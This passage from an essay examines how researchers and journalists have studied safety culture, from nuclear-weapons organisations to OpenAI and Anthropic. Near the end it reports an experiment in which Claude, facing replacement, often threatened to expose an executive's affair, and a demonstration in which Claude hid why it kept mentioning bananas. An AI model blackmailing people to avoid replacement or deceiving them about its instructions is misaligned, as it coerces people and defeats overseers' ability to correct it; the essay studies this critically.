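In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Sagan set the Berkeley team's ideas against those of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand or stop them. On this view, serious accidents are rare but unavoidable, however good the management. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan acknowledged that theorists on the Berkeley side did not naively believe that people could behave with perfect rationality.

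American nuclear weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because none had ever gone off by accident. Sagan used declassified records and interviews to look for near-accidents. Visiting a bomber base could not have settled the matter, since on almost any given day nothing would go wrong there. He found many near-accidents, including several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night during the crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder. The sabotage alarm spread to other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, incorrect wiring set off the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

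A 1968 accident near Thule, Greenland, showed how a safeguard could become a danger. A B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from an American radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. The bomber was there partly so that its crew could report whether the station was intact if communications failed. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the station, or a bomb had exploded nearby, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

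Sagan also thought the military had learned less from these episodes than it should have, because people who report a near miss risk being blamed for it. This weakens his own evidence too, since unreported incidents cannot appear in an archive. Later releases have added to the record. In *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list reported being unable to find in Sagan's book an incident from files that the journalist Eric Schlosser had obtained. Sagan's evidence may also be biased in the opposite direction, because he looked for alarming incidents and could not show how many a better organization would have had.

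### How much of the disagreement comes from access

The Berkeley team and Sagan formed such different impressions in large part because they had different access. Carrier crews repeat the same dangerous task hundreds of times a day in public view, so a visitor can watch them catch a mistake. Accidents with nuclear weapons are so rare that a visitor should expect to see none.

Suppose, for illustration, that one organization has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in a three-year study is 97% at the first and 99.7% at the second, so an uneventful study barely distinguishes them. Over 50 years, though, the first has about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second about 5%. Records that cover decades and include near misses distinguish them much better.

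Yet better access would not have settled everything. When an officer stops a nuclear-armed fighter on a runway, readers can still disagree about whether a safeguard worked or the organization was lucky. The two sides also disagreed about backups. The Berkeley team considered them necessary for reliability, while Sagan thought they could cause accidents by making a system harder to understand. Bourrier notes that La Porte and Perrow both served on a commission convened after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but went on to emphasize very different things.

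Part of the quarrel was about what the Berkeley researchers had claimed. In a 1994 journal symposium on Sagan's book, La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He argued that the team had described how certain organizations kept accidents rare, and had never promised that good management could prevent them altogether. He saw the team's work as complementary to Perrow's. The record mostly supports this reply. The 1987 article accepted that most organizations of this kind would eventually fail, and asked why a few had done so well. Rochlin had also worried that the label "high reliability" seemed to suggest these organizations had met some fixed standard. According to Bourrier, he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

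The reply makes the team's claim more defensible, but less useful to anyone deciding whether a particular organization is safe enough. A carrier can be remarkably reliable for what it does and still occasionally lose an aircraft, but the same rate of failure would be intolerable for nuclear weapons. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the reliability researchers' conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Haavik found in *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021) that the core arguments had hardly changed. If access had been the main obstacle, nearly three decades of further fieldwork and declassification should have brought the two sides closer. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about how to interpret near misses and how much safety to demand.

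### Studying Livermore from the outside

Gusterson, an anthropologist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the scientists who designed nuclear weapons at the national laboratory there. An anthropologist would normally have watched them at work, but their work was classified, so he relied mainly on interviews, documents and life in the surrounding community. He later called this approach "polymorphous engagement", which means meeting people in many settings and combining whatever sources are available. The fieldwork lasted two and a half years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

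The University of California Press summary of *Nuclear Rites*, the 1996 book that resulted from his research, describes many of the scientists as Christians who were deeply convinced that their work was moral, and some as liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. A visitor looking for recklessness or indifference would have misread them, because they had thought about the danger of nuclear weapons and had come to believe that building them made war less likely.

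Gusterson also learned how the laboratory turned newcomers into weapons designers. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he explained that nuclear tests, besides their scientific purpose, served as apprenticeships for young designers and helped to determine whose judgement counted. He did not need to see classified designs to learn this, because the scientists could talk about what tests meant for their careers without revealing how a bomb worked. An observer shut out of an AI lab's secure floors could similarly ask staff which projects earn promotion, or whose objections colleagues take seriously.

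Gusterson's continued contact with the laboratory proved valuable when American nuclear testing ended in the early 1990s. During his fieldwork, the laboratory insisted that it could not be sure its weapons were reliable without testing them. Within a decade it was saying that it could, and had built a consensus among its staff for the new position. A visitor at either time would have met sincere experts who agreed with one another. Only someone who had heard both positions could see how far the consensus had moved, and that the change favored the laboratory's survival. The change may still have been justified, since the government was paying for powerful new lasers and computers to replace the tests.

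Gusterson also studied a meeting he had not attended. In May 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue for more nuclear tests in front of three physicists who favoured a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present, including O'Leary. Their accounts differed, but all ten agreed that the meeting had gone badly for the directors. Agreement between people on opposite sides is fairly strong evidence, and far better than one participant's recollection.

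The most serious limitation is that Gusterson could not check the technical claims he heard. On his last visit before writing the essay, designers told him that they had great confidence in the stockpile, and on a tour of the laboratory's giant laser he saw a banner stating that the programme replacing nuclear tests was working. He contrasted these claims with a 2012 government report, which complained that the laser's shots were not producing the energy that computer simulations had predicted. None of this evidence showed whether the weapons were reliable.

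Gusterson's sympathies are also open to question. He had been an anti-nuclear activist, but by the time MIT News published *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he considered the scientists' work "important and honorable". This could be capture, or he may have found his opponents more thoughtful than he had supposed. His change of heart fits either explanation, so his later writing is a better guide, and in it he kept questioning the laboratory's claims and recording private worries. One retired designer had told him that an inexperienced colleague with a computer code was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes his judgement is excellent.

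### What takes time to see, and what only records preserve

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reprints a passage in which the writer Tom Wolfe described a carrier's flight deck as a frying pan "out on the very edge of control". The crew's constant radio chatter made little sense to the Berkeley researchers at first. With experience, they realized that veteran sailors were hardly listening to the words, but were monitoring the chatter for any departure from the routine and reacted almost instantly when they heard one. The danger that impressed Wolfe was real, but a newcomer could not easily see how the crew controlled it.

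Longer contact also lets an observer compare how an organization works at different times. Because the Berkeley researchers knew what normal preparation looked like, they could tell how losing two weeks of training had affected a crew. People may also speak more freely once they know the observer, or once their superiors have left. Vaughan attended a two-day retreat for 40 NASA leaders in October 2003, after the Columbia report came out. A senior administrator from headquarters opened it by warning them that not everything in the report was true. The next day, with the administrator absent, leaders of the shuttle and space station programmes agreed that headquarters was the main obstacle to safety.

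Even a permanent observer at NASA could not have watched everyone on the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch, because the 34 participants were in three different places. Nobody brought them all together afterwards to work out what had happened. Many learned what their colleagues elsewhere had been doing only when they read the draft in which Vaughan reconstructed the evening by comparing everyone's testimony. Records also preserve what people believed before they knew the outcome, which participants often find hard to remember accurately.

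But records have gaps too. On the carriers, a wrong setting corrected in time was not a reportable incident, so nobody wrote it down. An investigator could not have learned from the ship's files how often the crew caught such mistakes, or whether the mistakes were becoming more common. Vaughan noted that the archive she used contained almost no women's views of NASA. She later thought that interviewing some of the agency's female staff would have helped her judge whether a macho culture had contributed to the disaster.

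At a dinner with NASA's leaders after the Columbia report, Vaughan suggested that the agency pay for ethnographers to work throughout the organization and report regularly on its culture, with new ones replacing them every year "to avoid acculturation". The manager of the space station programme liked the idea, and in January 2004 Vaughan wrote a proposal for a study there. By then, headquarters had asked for bids on an agency-wide study of culture, giving applicants about a month and requiring data on cultural change within six months. In February the manager dropped Vaughan's project, worried about the politics if its results conflicted with those of the larger study.

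## Ethnographies of AI developers

Ordinary scientific laboratories are easier to enter than weapons laboratories, and researchers have observed the work inside them since the 1970s. Bruno Latour spent about two years in a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California that studied brain hormones. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar traced how a claim became a fact there. At first, scientists qualified a new claim by noting, for example, who had suggested it and on what evidence. If the claim survived the arguments that followed, they gradually dropped the qualifications and came to take it for granted. Someone who read only the later papers would not have known how much had been disputed.

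In the 1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork among people building expert systems, AI programs that imitated specialists such as doctors by applying rules drawn from interviews with them. When Forsythe asked the builders about their work, they talked about writing code and solving problems. But she saw them spend much of their time in meetings, answering email and looking after machines, which they hardly counted as work. She argued that they overlooked the same things in the experts they interviewed, and so built systems that left out much of what the experts knew. Interviews about safety at an AI lab could have similar gaps. A researcher might describe the tests she ran but not think to mention the argument over who had to approve the results.

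For *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021), Florian Jaton joined a university image-processing laboratory and learned to program so that he could follow the work. One group wanted a program to find the parts of a photograph that people notice. To build and test it, the group needed photographs with the right answers already marked, so it chose pictures and paid people online to mark what stood out. These choices determined what would count as a good algorithm. Safety testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and readers of their published scores seldom learn which definitions they rejected.

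### An audit trail kept by an ethnographer

Modeling his method on Jaton's, Wu (2024) proposed in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* that ethnographers should keep running records inside AI labs. From October to December 2023, he studied a lab at a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats and supports small and developing states. The lab was building a system to transcribe and summarize international conferences. Wu visited its Belgrade office twice and joined other meetings online. He recorded meetings and interviews with people's consent, collected documents and drawings, and examined some of the code. He kept his observations separate from his interpretations in his notes.

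One decision he documented concerned a chatbot that answered questions about countries' statements at the UN General Assembly. It retrieved the passages closest in meaning to the question. The lab's manager worried that a passage could mislead when separated from its context. If Donald Trump called for a border wall while president, for instance, that was probably the official American position, but otherwise it was only his own. The lab gave the chatbot a "source" button that let users read the retrieved passages and judge the answer for themselves.

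Wu considered this an ethical decision because people could have relied on false answers about what governments had said. The manager never called it ethical and treated it as a matter of how well the system performed. So an observer who attended only meetings with "ethics" or "safety" on the agenda could easily have missed it.

Programmers already keep audit trails, chronological logs of every change to a system, often using software to record the changes automatically. Wu's "ethnographic audit trail" would supplement them. A social scientist or ethicist working in the lab would record why developers made important choices, which alternatives they considered and who influenced them. Auditors could use this record as evidence. Wu argued that auditors arrive after the developers have finished and otherwise have to rely on interviews and official documents that leave out the rejected options.

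Wu acknowledged that nobody has tested the idea, and keeping up with every small change to a large system may be impossible. Wu also wanted the ethnographer to present findings to the developers periodically and encourage them to think about ethics. That might improve the lab, but it would make it harder to tell how the lab behaves without an ethnographer. Wu had a similar difficulty, because he was a paid intern at the foundation and wrote a script for the summarizing system he was studying. He disclosed the internship and said his research was academically independent.

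The internship also gave Wu access to the lab. He noticed a "skill-to-access ratio", meaning that the more programming a visitor can do, the more the lab lets them see. Few social scientists could program well enough to be useful at a frontier lab, and those who could might be tempted to take a job there.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on even fuller access. One of the researchers joined a three-person team at a private American university for 12 weeks in 2025, while it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. She observed the team for 70.8 hours, attended its daily meetings and could read its Slack channels and email. The team wanted teaching experts to supply model conversations and judge the chatbot's answers, but the experts had limited time and found the repetitive tasks tiring. So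 the developers generated additional data and had a language model do some of the scoring. An observer of safety testing would want to see this kind of decision, about how far automatic checks can replace human ones when time is short. In this project, though, a bad decision would have led to some poor teaching advice. Neither this study nor Wu's shows how developers behave when caution would cost their employer a great deal.

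### Ethics staff at technology companies

Interviews can reach people whose employers would not admit an ethnographer. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Many of the others declined because of secrecy agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The team also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

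Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly and willing in principle, but lacked authority themselves. Product managers controlled the time and money, and tended to resist recommendations that would delay a launch. Morgan, a former engineer, said that "No VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch (the names are pseudonyms). James, an intern, was assigned to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful engagement alone than by reducing it, but never saw anyone produce any. His team had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what others had already tried. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, quit partly because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection if something went wrong near a launch.

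These accounts bear directly on safety culture because they describe what happens when caution conflicts with a deadline, but it is hard to know how typical they are. Discontented people may have been more willing to talk, or agreements may have kept the people with the worst stories silent. Ethics staff at almost any company would probably like more authority, so the general complaint does little to distinguish good employers from bad ones. Specific claims, such as that nobody on the ethics team could block a launch, are more useful because someone with access to the company's rules could check them.

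The most instructive interview may have been with Siva, a director at a large company who did not work on ethics. Siva had never needed to consult the fairness team and said that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Ali and colleagues knew that academics had repeatedly criticized that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A visitor who did not know this might have recorded the director's assurance without questioning it. Another interviewee, Kate, rarely said "ethics" or "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Like the manager in Belgrade, she was doing work that an observer could miss by listening only for certain terms.

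To protect Siva, the researchers withheld the name of his company and which part of it he worked in. This anonymity means readers can learn about a common problem in the industry but can't tell which companies have it.

### The community around the labs

Other researchers have studied people concerned about AI safety wherever they work. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They had spread into technology companies, universities and policy organizations.

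In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the project began in 2022 with a look at the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Members of the community typically came from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy and had read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

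Ahmed is plainly a critic, and in the interview called many of the community's fears speculative. The description may still be accurate, but a sympathetic researcher might have seen the same quick exchange of drafts as a sensible response to a fast-moving danger. The field has also changed since 2022. Silva and Oduro (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that the share of safety papers at ten leading AI conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so many of today's safety researchers probably arrived after the project began.

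In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described going to AI industry parties and conferences in San Francisco and having hour-long conversations with researchers at frontier labs. She calls these conversations "AI ethnographies", though she was asking people about their views, not watching them work. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea. She said most people she knew in the industry expected mass job losses within a few years.

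A few influential people told Sun that they didn't mind whether humans stayed in charge, or that they would prefer humans didn't. She cautioned that this view was not common inside the labs. She also reported that "doomer", a label for people who fear an AI catastrophe, had become an insult in Silicon Valley. She thought this discouraged young people from careful work, although technical safety research seemed less affected. All her conversations with lab researchers were off the record, which probably made the researchers franker, but readers cannot check what they said or how many said it. Some of the researchers were Sun's friends.

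Studying a community is different from observing a company's decisions. Employees of rival labs may read the same forums and go to the same parties. If a careful lab and a careless one both recruit from this community, knowing its beliefs barely helps an observer tell the labs apart. People with the same beliefs may also act differently. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone may want to delay a dangerous model, or to release it before a less careful rival gets ahead. Ahmed and Sun can tell an observer which arguments people at a lab are likely to find persuasive and which would seem odd. To learn which argument prevailed in a decision, the observer has to attend the discussion, talk to people who did, or read the records.

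### Why the frontier labs are missing

Searches turn up no independent, published ethnography of safety work inside a frontier AI lab, though one may be in progress or may have appeared somewhere obscure. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, once announced a talk on unfinished research by Ahmed's group into how people work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The closest published studies are of a university's teaching chatbot and a foundation's conference summaries.

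Secrecy is the obvious explanation. Agreements stopped people from giving Ali's team even an hour of their time, and they would be a much greater obstacle to a researcher who needed dozens of colleagues to cooperate for a year. Gusterson dealt with a similar problem at Livermore by studying the scientists' lives outside the classified areas, but a secrecy agreement still binds employees when they are away from work.

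Still, secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show embedded evaluators material at least as sensitive as most of what an ethnographer would need. The companies may also see more benefit in admitting evaluators, who can help them learn whether a model is dangerous and can reassure customers and governments if it is not. An ethnographer might stay for a year and conclude that managers don't listen to bad news. This is a guess, and no public record shows how many ethnographers have asked for access or what the labs told them.

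Perhaps few researchers have asked to study AI developers. AI safety is a technical field, and hardly anyone in it studies people. Silva and Oduro identified 2,182 safety papers, of which about two dozen (1.1%) were studies of people, compared with 10.5% of papers on AI ethics. That figure covers research on any kind of person, so the share based on watching developers at work must be smaller. The count is rough because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. It also covers only conferences, while ethnographers are more likely to write books or publish in sociology journals.

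Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what kept them from doing more research on people. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, with an average of 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Complying with research ethics rules averaged only 1.0. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost an estimated $300,000. A third said that fieldwork might take ten times as long as other research and produce a smaller study.

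The survey covered research into AI's effects on people, so it cannot directly explain why nobody has studied lab staff. But the same shortages would affect an ethnographer, probably more severely. Respondents wanted to do more research on people than they were doing, and preferred field studies to laboratory ones. Some junior researchers said their supervisors discouraged such work.

A lab can also change faster than an ethnographer can write about it. Vaughan spent ten years on her Challenger book, and it was still useful, partly because NASA was still flying the shuttle. In ten years, a frontier lab's current models will be obsolete, and reorganizations will have eliminated many of its teams. Frequent short reports would help, but they would also give the lab more opportunities to object while the ethnographer still needed its cooperation.

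### Publication and research ethics

Even if a lab lets an ethnographer in, it may check the draft for confidential material, and cutting two or three quotations or episodes may remove the finding. Employees also know that they can lose their jobs over research. Several of Ali's interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google in 2020 followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

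Burrell and Metcalf (2024), introducing a special issue of *First Monday* on "Ideologies of AI", argued that the wealth and power of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. They did not measure this effect, and authors have other reasons to leave out office politics. Whatever the cause, published papers are a poor guide to how labs work. Readers may not even be able to tell from them whether anyone else checked the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but if such checks were routine, at least some should have cited one.

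Ethnography in a workplace is harder to do ethically than a survey. Once managers have agreed to an ethnographer's presence, staff may feel unable to refuse. Pseudonyms offer little protection in a small group. Anyone who knew the chatbot team that Szymanski and colleagues studied could work out who the "technical lead" was, because the team had only one. At a frontier lab, an ethnographer who had promised to keep everything confidential might also learn that a model about to be released was dangerous. The ethnographer and the lab would have to agree in advance on when safety overrides that promise, and tell the staff. Some of them would then say less.

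### Social scientists on the payroll

AI companies employ their own social scientists, who already have the access, clearance and time for such research. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of how using Claude had changed the work of its engineers and researchers, based on a survey of 132 of them and 53 interviews. It reported some unwelcome effects, including employees' worries about losing skills. A company can therefore publish mildly uncomfortable findings about its staff, but it is unclear whether it would publish a study showing that managers had overruled its safety testers. If it did not, outsiders would not normally know that the study existed.

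This makes favourable studies by company employees weak evidence, like an example chosen by a press officer. They would be stronger evidence if the company announced each study before it began and promised to publish the results regardless. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, a policy manager at a non-profit, objected to how readily people trust evidence from the labs, which have a commercial interest in making their models look robust. The same interest applies to research on how the labs treat safety. Company researchers would also face the pressures that Dave described, since their promotion depends on the employer they are studying.

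Joint projects could combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's freedom. One researcher on Ali's team worked at Google, while the lead author, who was at Stanford, conducted every interview. The team published findings unflattering to the industry, though it named no company. A similar team could study safety decisions at a single lab, with the outsiders choosing whom to interview and keeping the notes. Employees could then speak to someone outside the company, and their employer could not quietly shelve the results.

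## Journalists admitted to AI labs

Several journalists have been inside frontier labs. Unlike most academics who study the industry, they name the company, so their reporting can affect the reputations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Readers can assess a profile of an AI lab by asking how the reporter collected the evidence. It matters how long the reporter stayed, which rooms were off limits, who chose the interviewees, whether the reporter obtained documents the company had not offered, and whether the reporter saw anyone make a decision about safety. Profiles rarely include all of this information. Reporters often reveal more about their access later, in interviews and books.

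### Karen Hao at OpenAI

In August 2019 Karen Hao, then a reporter at MIT Technology Review, spent three days at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Few people outside AI research had heard of the company. It had begun as a nonprofit committed to sharing its research, but needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as DeepMind. Earlier that year it had set up a for-profit arm that, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

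Hao described the visit in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, greeted her by saying that the company had never given anyone so much access. She later learned that a security guard had her photograph and had been told to watch for her in case she came without approval. A company with valuable research might reasonably take that precaution, but it was odder at one that had promised openness. Hao began to wonder what OpenAI was hiding.

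Much of what Hao learned from the visit itself was what OpenAI's leaders wanted to tell her. Over lunch, Brockman kept reciting the company's 2018 charter, in which it promised to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. Dario Amodei, then the research director, said that whenever something about these future systems worried him, he created a team to work on it. Hao thought he seemed sincere, but she had no way to find out in three days whether those teams could stop anything.

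Hao conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, most of them after the visit. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. She also obtained internal documents, and the article's most specific findings came from this later work. One document set out what OpenAI expected of technical staff at each level of seniority. Junior employees had to understand and internalize the charter, and the most senior had to hold colleagues to it. Sources also told her about a secret project to train a model on text, images and other data with enormous computing power. Managers barred interns from the company meeting where they announced it.

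The document about seniority is the kind of evidence INSAG recommended looking for, because it concerns what managers reward. But it is hard to interpret, because employees whose promotion depends on upholding a charter may feel entitled to object when a project seems to break it, or they may learn to present every project as consistent with it.

Hao concluded that there was a "misalignment" between what OpenAI espoused in public and how it operated in private. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that she had discovered this "over three days at OpenAI's office", but Hao's own article also credited the interviews. Most of her evidence about the company's practice came from people speaking without permission, while the visit mostly showed her its ideals. Someone who read only The Next Web's summary would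 therefore overestimate how well a short, supervised visit can expose a gap between the two.

Relatively little of the article concerned safety decisions. The main one was OpenAI's choice in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, because people might misuse it. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI told Hao that it had decided after a series of internal discussions, and it released the full model that November. Hao visited six months after those discussions, so she could only gather people's recollections of them. OpenAI also had no plans to sell GPT-2, so it gave up little by withholding the model, and a careless lab that enjoyed attention might have done the same.

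Elon Musk, a co-founder of the lab, responded to the article by calling for transparency and regulation, and tweeted that his confidence in Amodei "for safety is not high", according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. He had left in 2018, so his comments are weak evidence about the lab in 2020.

Sam Altman's reaction is better evidence, because he was writing to his own staff. According to Hao's book, he told them in an email that the article was clearly bad, though not catastrophic. He accepted as fair its criticism that OpenAI differed from how people perceived it, but suggested adjusting the company's public message. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and OpenAI had already begun to investigate it. Almost any company would investigate a leak, so the investigation is weak evidence of how careful the lab was. Altman's proposal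 to change the message and not the practices is more revealing, if Hao's account of the email is fair. She was a party to the dispute, and readers have only the passages she chose.

OpenAI did not speak to Hao again for three years. She had needed its cooperation for only three days, so she could write critically without risking access she still needed. Other reporters, however, could see how OpenAI had responded. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes her as one of the few journalists to gain access to the company's inner world.

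### Gideon Lewis-Kraus at Anthropic

Lewis-Kraus needed Anthropic to admit him repeatedly, and he explained how he arranged this on a *New Yorker* podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?* (2026). He wrote to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder he had met about ten years earlier at Google, and asked to make four or five visits over seven or eight months. To his surprise, the company agreed.

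He had told Olah that the story would not be about corporate power, geopolitics or regulation. He wanted to know what anyone could say with certainty about how language models work, and he preferred to hear it from ordinary researchers than from executives. He set these limits himself, so Anthropic did not have to impose them. But his promise not to write about corporate power also excluded much of the question of who can overrule whom. It would be unfair to fault the profile for not investigating management decisions, which he never set out to do, but this omission limits its value as evidence about safety culture.

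In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), a journalist said that only two floors of the lab were open to visitors. One had the café, some conference rooms and desks where an outsider could safely glimpse a screen, and the other had the cafeteria. "There was no going elsewhere. I mean, I tried," he said. He described his public relations minders as gracious, gentle and firm.

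He spoke to about 75 employees, far more than most profile writers do. He acknowledged some selection bias, because he sought out people whose research he already wanted to follow. Many of them studied how Claude works or what values it has, and researchers like these are probably among the most safety-minded people at any lab. Employees who negotiate with large customers or set launch dates might have given a different impression.

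He saw a demonstration in which Joshua Batson, a mathematician at Anthropic, secretly instructed Claude to steer every conversation towards bananas and never admit why. When asked about quantum mechanics, Claude compared it to a banana, and when Batson questioned this, it denied knowing where the banana had come from. Batson used an internal tool to examine which ideas were active inside the model at that moment. Some related to anxiety and others to playful performance, which suggested that Claude was treating the exchange as a game rather than a serious attempt to deceive.

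The demonstration is fairly good evidence that Anthropic can sometimes tell a lie from a joke by looking inside a model. It is much weaker evidence about the company's priorities, because Batson chose the example and nothing depended on the result. A visitor would learn more by asking whether anything the tool revealed had ever delayed a release, and who had made that decision.

Lewis-Kraus could see change because he visited several times. On his early trips, engineers told him that the share of code they wrote by hand had fallen from 100% to 60% in a few months. By September 2025 it was about 20%, and when the magazine fact-checked the article, one engineer put his own share at zero. These are the engineers' own estimates, but a reporter who had come only in May would have missed most of the decline. If he had asked on each visit how long pre-release tests had taken, he could have seen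 any trend in caution in much the same way.

### What he learned about safety

Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that almost everyone at Anthropic felt the company and the whole industry were moving too quickly. Some said openly that they should slow down or even stop. Others thought that if Anthropic held back, less scrupulous companies would take the lead. He found little conflict among the staff, who seemed to trust one another.

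On the podcast he stressed how much people at Anthropic disagreed. Some lay awake thinking that AI development should probably stop, while others thought such fears were ridiculous. He strongly suspected that a reporter would find the same range of opinion at Google and OpenAI, though he didn't know about Elon Musk's company xAI. If he is right, the range at Anthropic doesn't help show whether it is safer than those two. The widespread unease had also not stopped Anthropic from competing in a race that, by his account, produced a new model every month or two.

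He did learn about one decision to delay a release. According to StationLM's transcript, Anthropic might have been able to release Claude in the summer of 2022, three or four months before ChatGPT. The company held back because it thought the model needed more monitoring and wasn't sure the model was safe. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users within about two months, and Anthropic released Claude in spring 2023 to stay viable.

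In hindsight, Anthropic seems to have lost a great deal by delaying the release, but it could not have known how successful ChatGPT would be. Its founders say they were not sure at the time that they wanted to sell anything. So the company knowingly gave up much less than it lost. The decision is still mildly favourable evidence about its safety culture, since a lab that cared only about being first would have released the model. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew what the extra months of monitoring had found, and whether anyone at Anthropic thought the model was still not ready in 2023.

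Lewis-Kraus also said that whenever Anthropic releases a new model, it gathers people with advanced training in biology in a hotel room and has them try to make a biological weapon with Claude's help, to see how much the model adds to what they could do without it. His account shows that Anthropic tests for this danger, but not how it responds when it finds it. A researcher with access to the company's records could check how many people took part, how well they did and what result would have blocked the release.

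The clearest sign of Anthropic's priorities during that period was visible without access to its offices. When Lewis-Kraus spoke to Fresh Air in February 2026, the Pentagon was considering ending its business with Anthropic because the company would not allow certain military uses of Claude. Risking the loss of a powerful customer over a restriction is a fairly costly way to signal priorities, although it may also win the company admirers among its employees and other customers.

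The same week, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had not confirmed this. Lewis-Kraus thought the company seemed surprised, and said it had little control over how its partners used Claude. After months of visits, he could still only guess whether a lab can tell how customers use its models, which is an important safety question.

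Lewis-Kraus thought well of the staff and said he was glad they were the ones doing the work. A reader who commented on his article in the magazine's newsletter objected to an introductory line that called nearly all of them people of integrity. The reader was one of the authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirated sources, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement. The settlement also covered Lewis-Kraus's own book, but he told Fresh Air that the issue did not bother him much and that he had not discussed it much with the staff. Copying books is not a safety failure in the sense used here, but the case shows that a visitor may learn little about a company's conduct from the character of its researchers, who probably had no say in the copying.

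### A candid remark about the blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude played an email assistant at an invented company. The emails revealed that a new executive planned to replace the assistant with another model and was having an affair with the chief executive's wife. The researchers set up the scenario so that Claude could not reach anyone else in charge. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

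Some critics dismissed the result as marketing. Others argued that Claude had recognized the plot of a pulp thriller and acted it out. Anthropic largely agreed with the second group, but replied that a model that acts out a story could still be dangerous if it has real powers. One critic, writing under a pseudonym, rebuilt the scenario with more realistic details, expecting the blackmail to disappear. According to Lewis-Kraus, Claude blackmailed the executive just as often.

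In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told Lewis-Kraus that the company had staged the experiment "to have something to describe to policymakers". The team wanted results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk of misaligned AI.

Access probably explains why the reporter heard this remark, since people are more likely to speak this freely to a reporter they expect to see again. The lab's selection of flattering material does not explain it, because a press officer would be unlikely to volunteer a remark that critics can quote as a confession.

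The remark also affects how to read the experiment. If researchers designed the scenario to be vivid, its results show that Claude can behave this way but are weak evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office. The same limit applies whenever someone searches for a striking case. The result could still be real, and the critic's failure to make the blackmail disappear is decent evidence that it was.

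It is less clear what the remark implies about Anthropic's safety culture. Researchers who fear a catastrophe would want politicians to take it seriously, but so would a company that hopes to shape the laws its rivals must obey. A reporter could try to distinguish these motives by asking whether the team also publishes its dull results, and whether managers have ever given up something valuable because of an alarming result.

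### Briefer visits and a book

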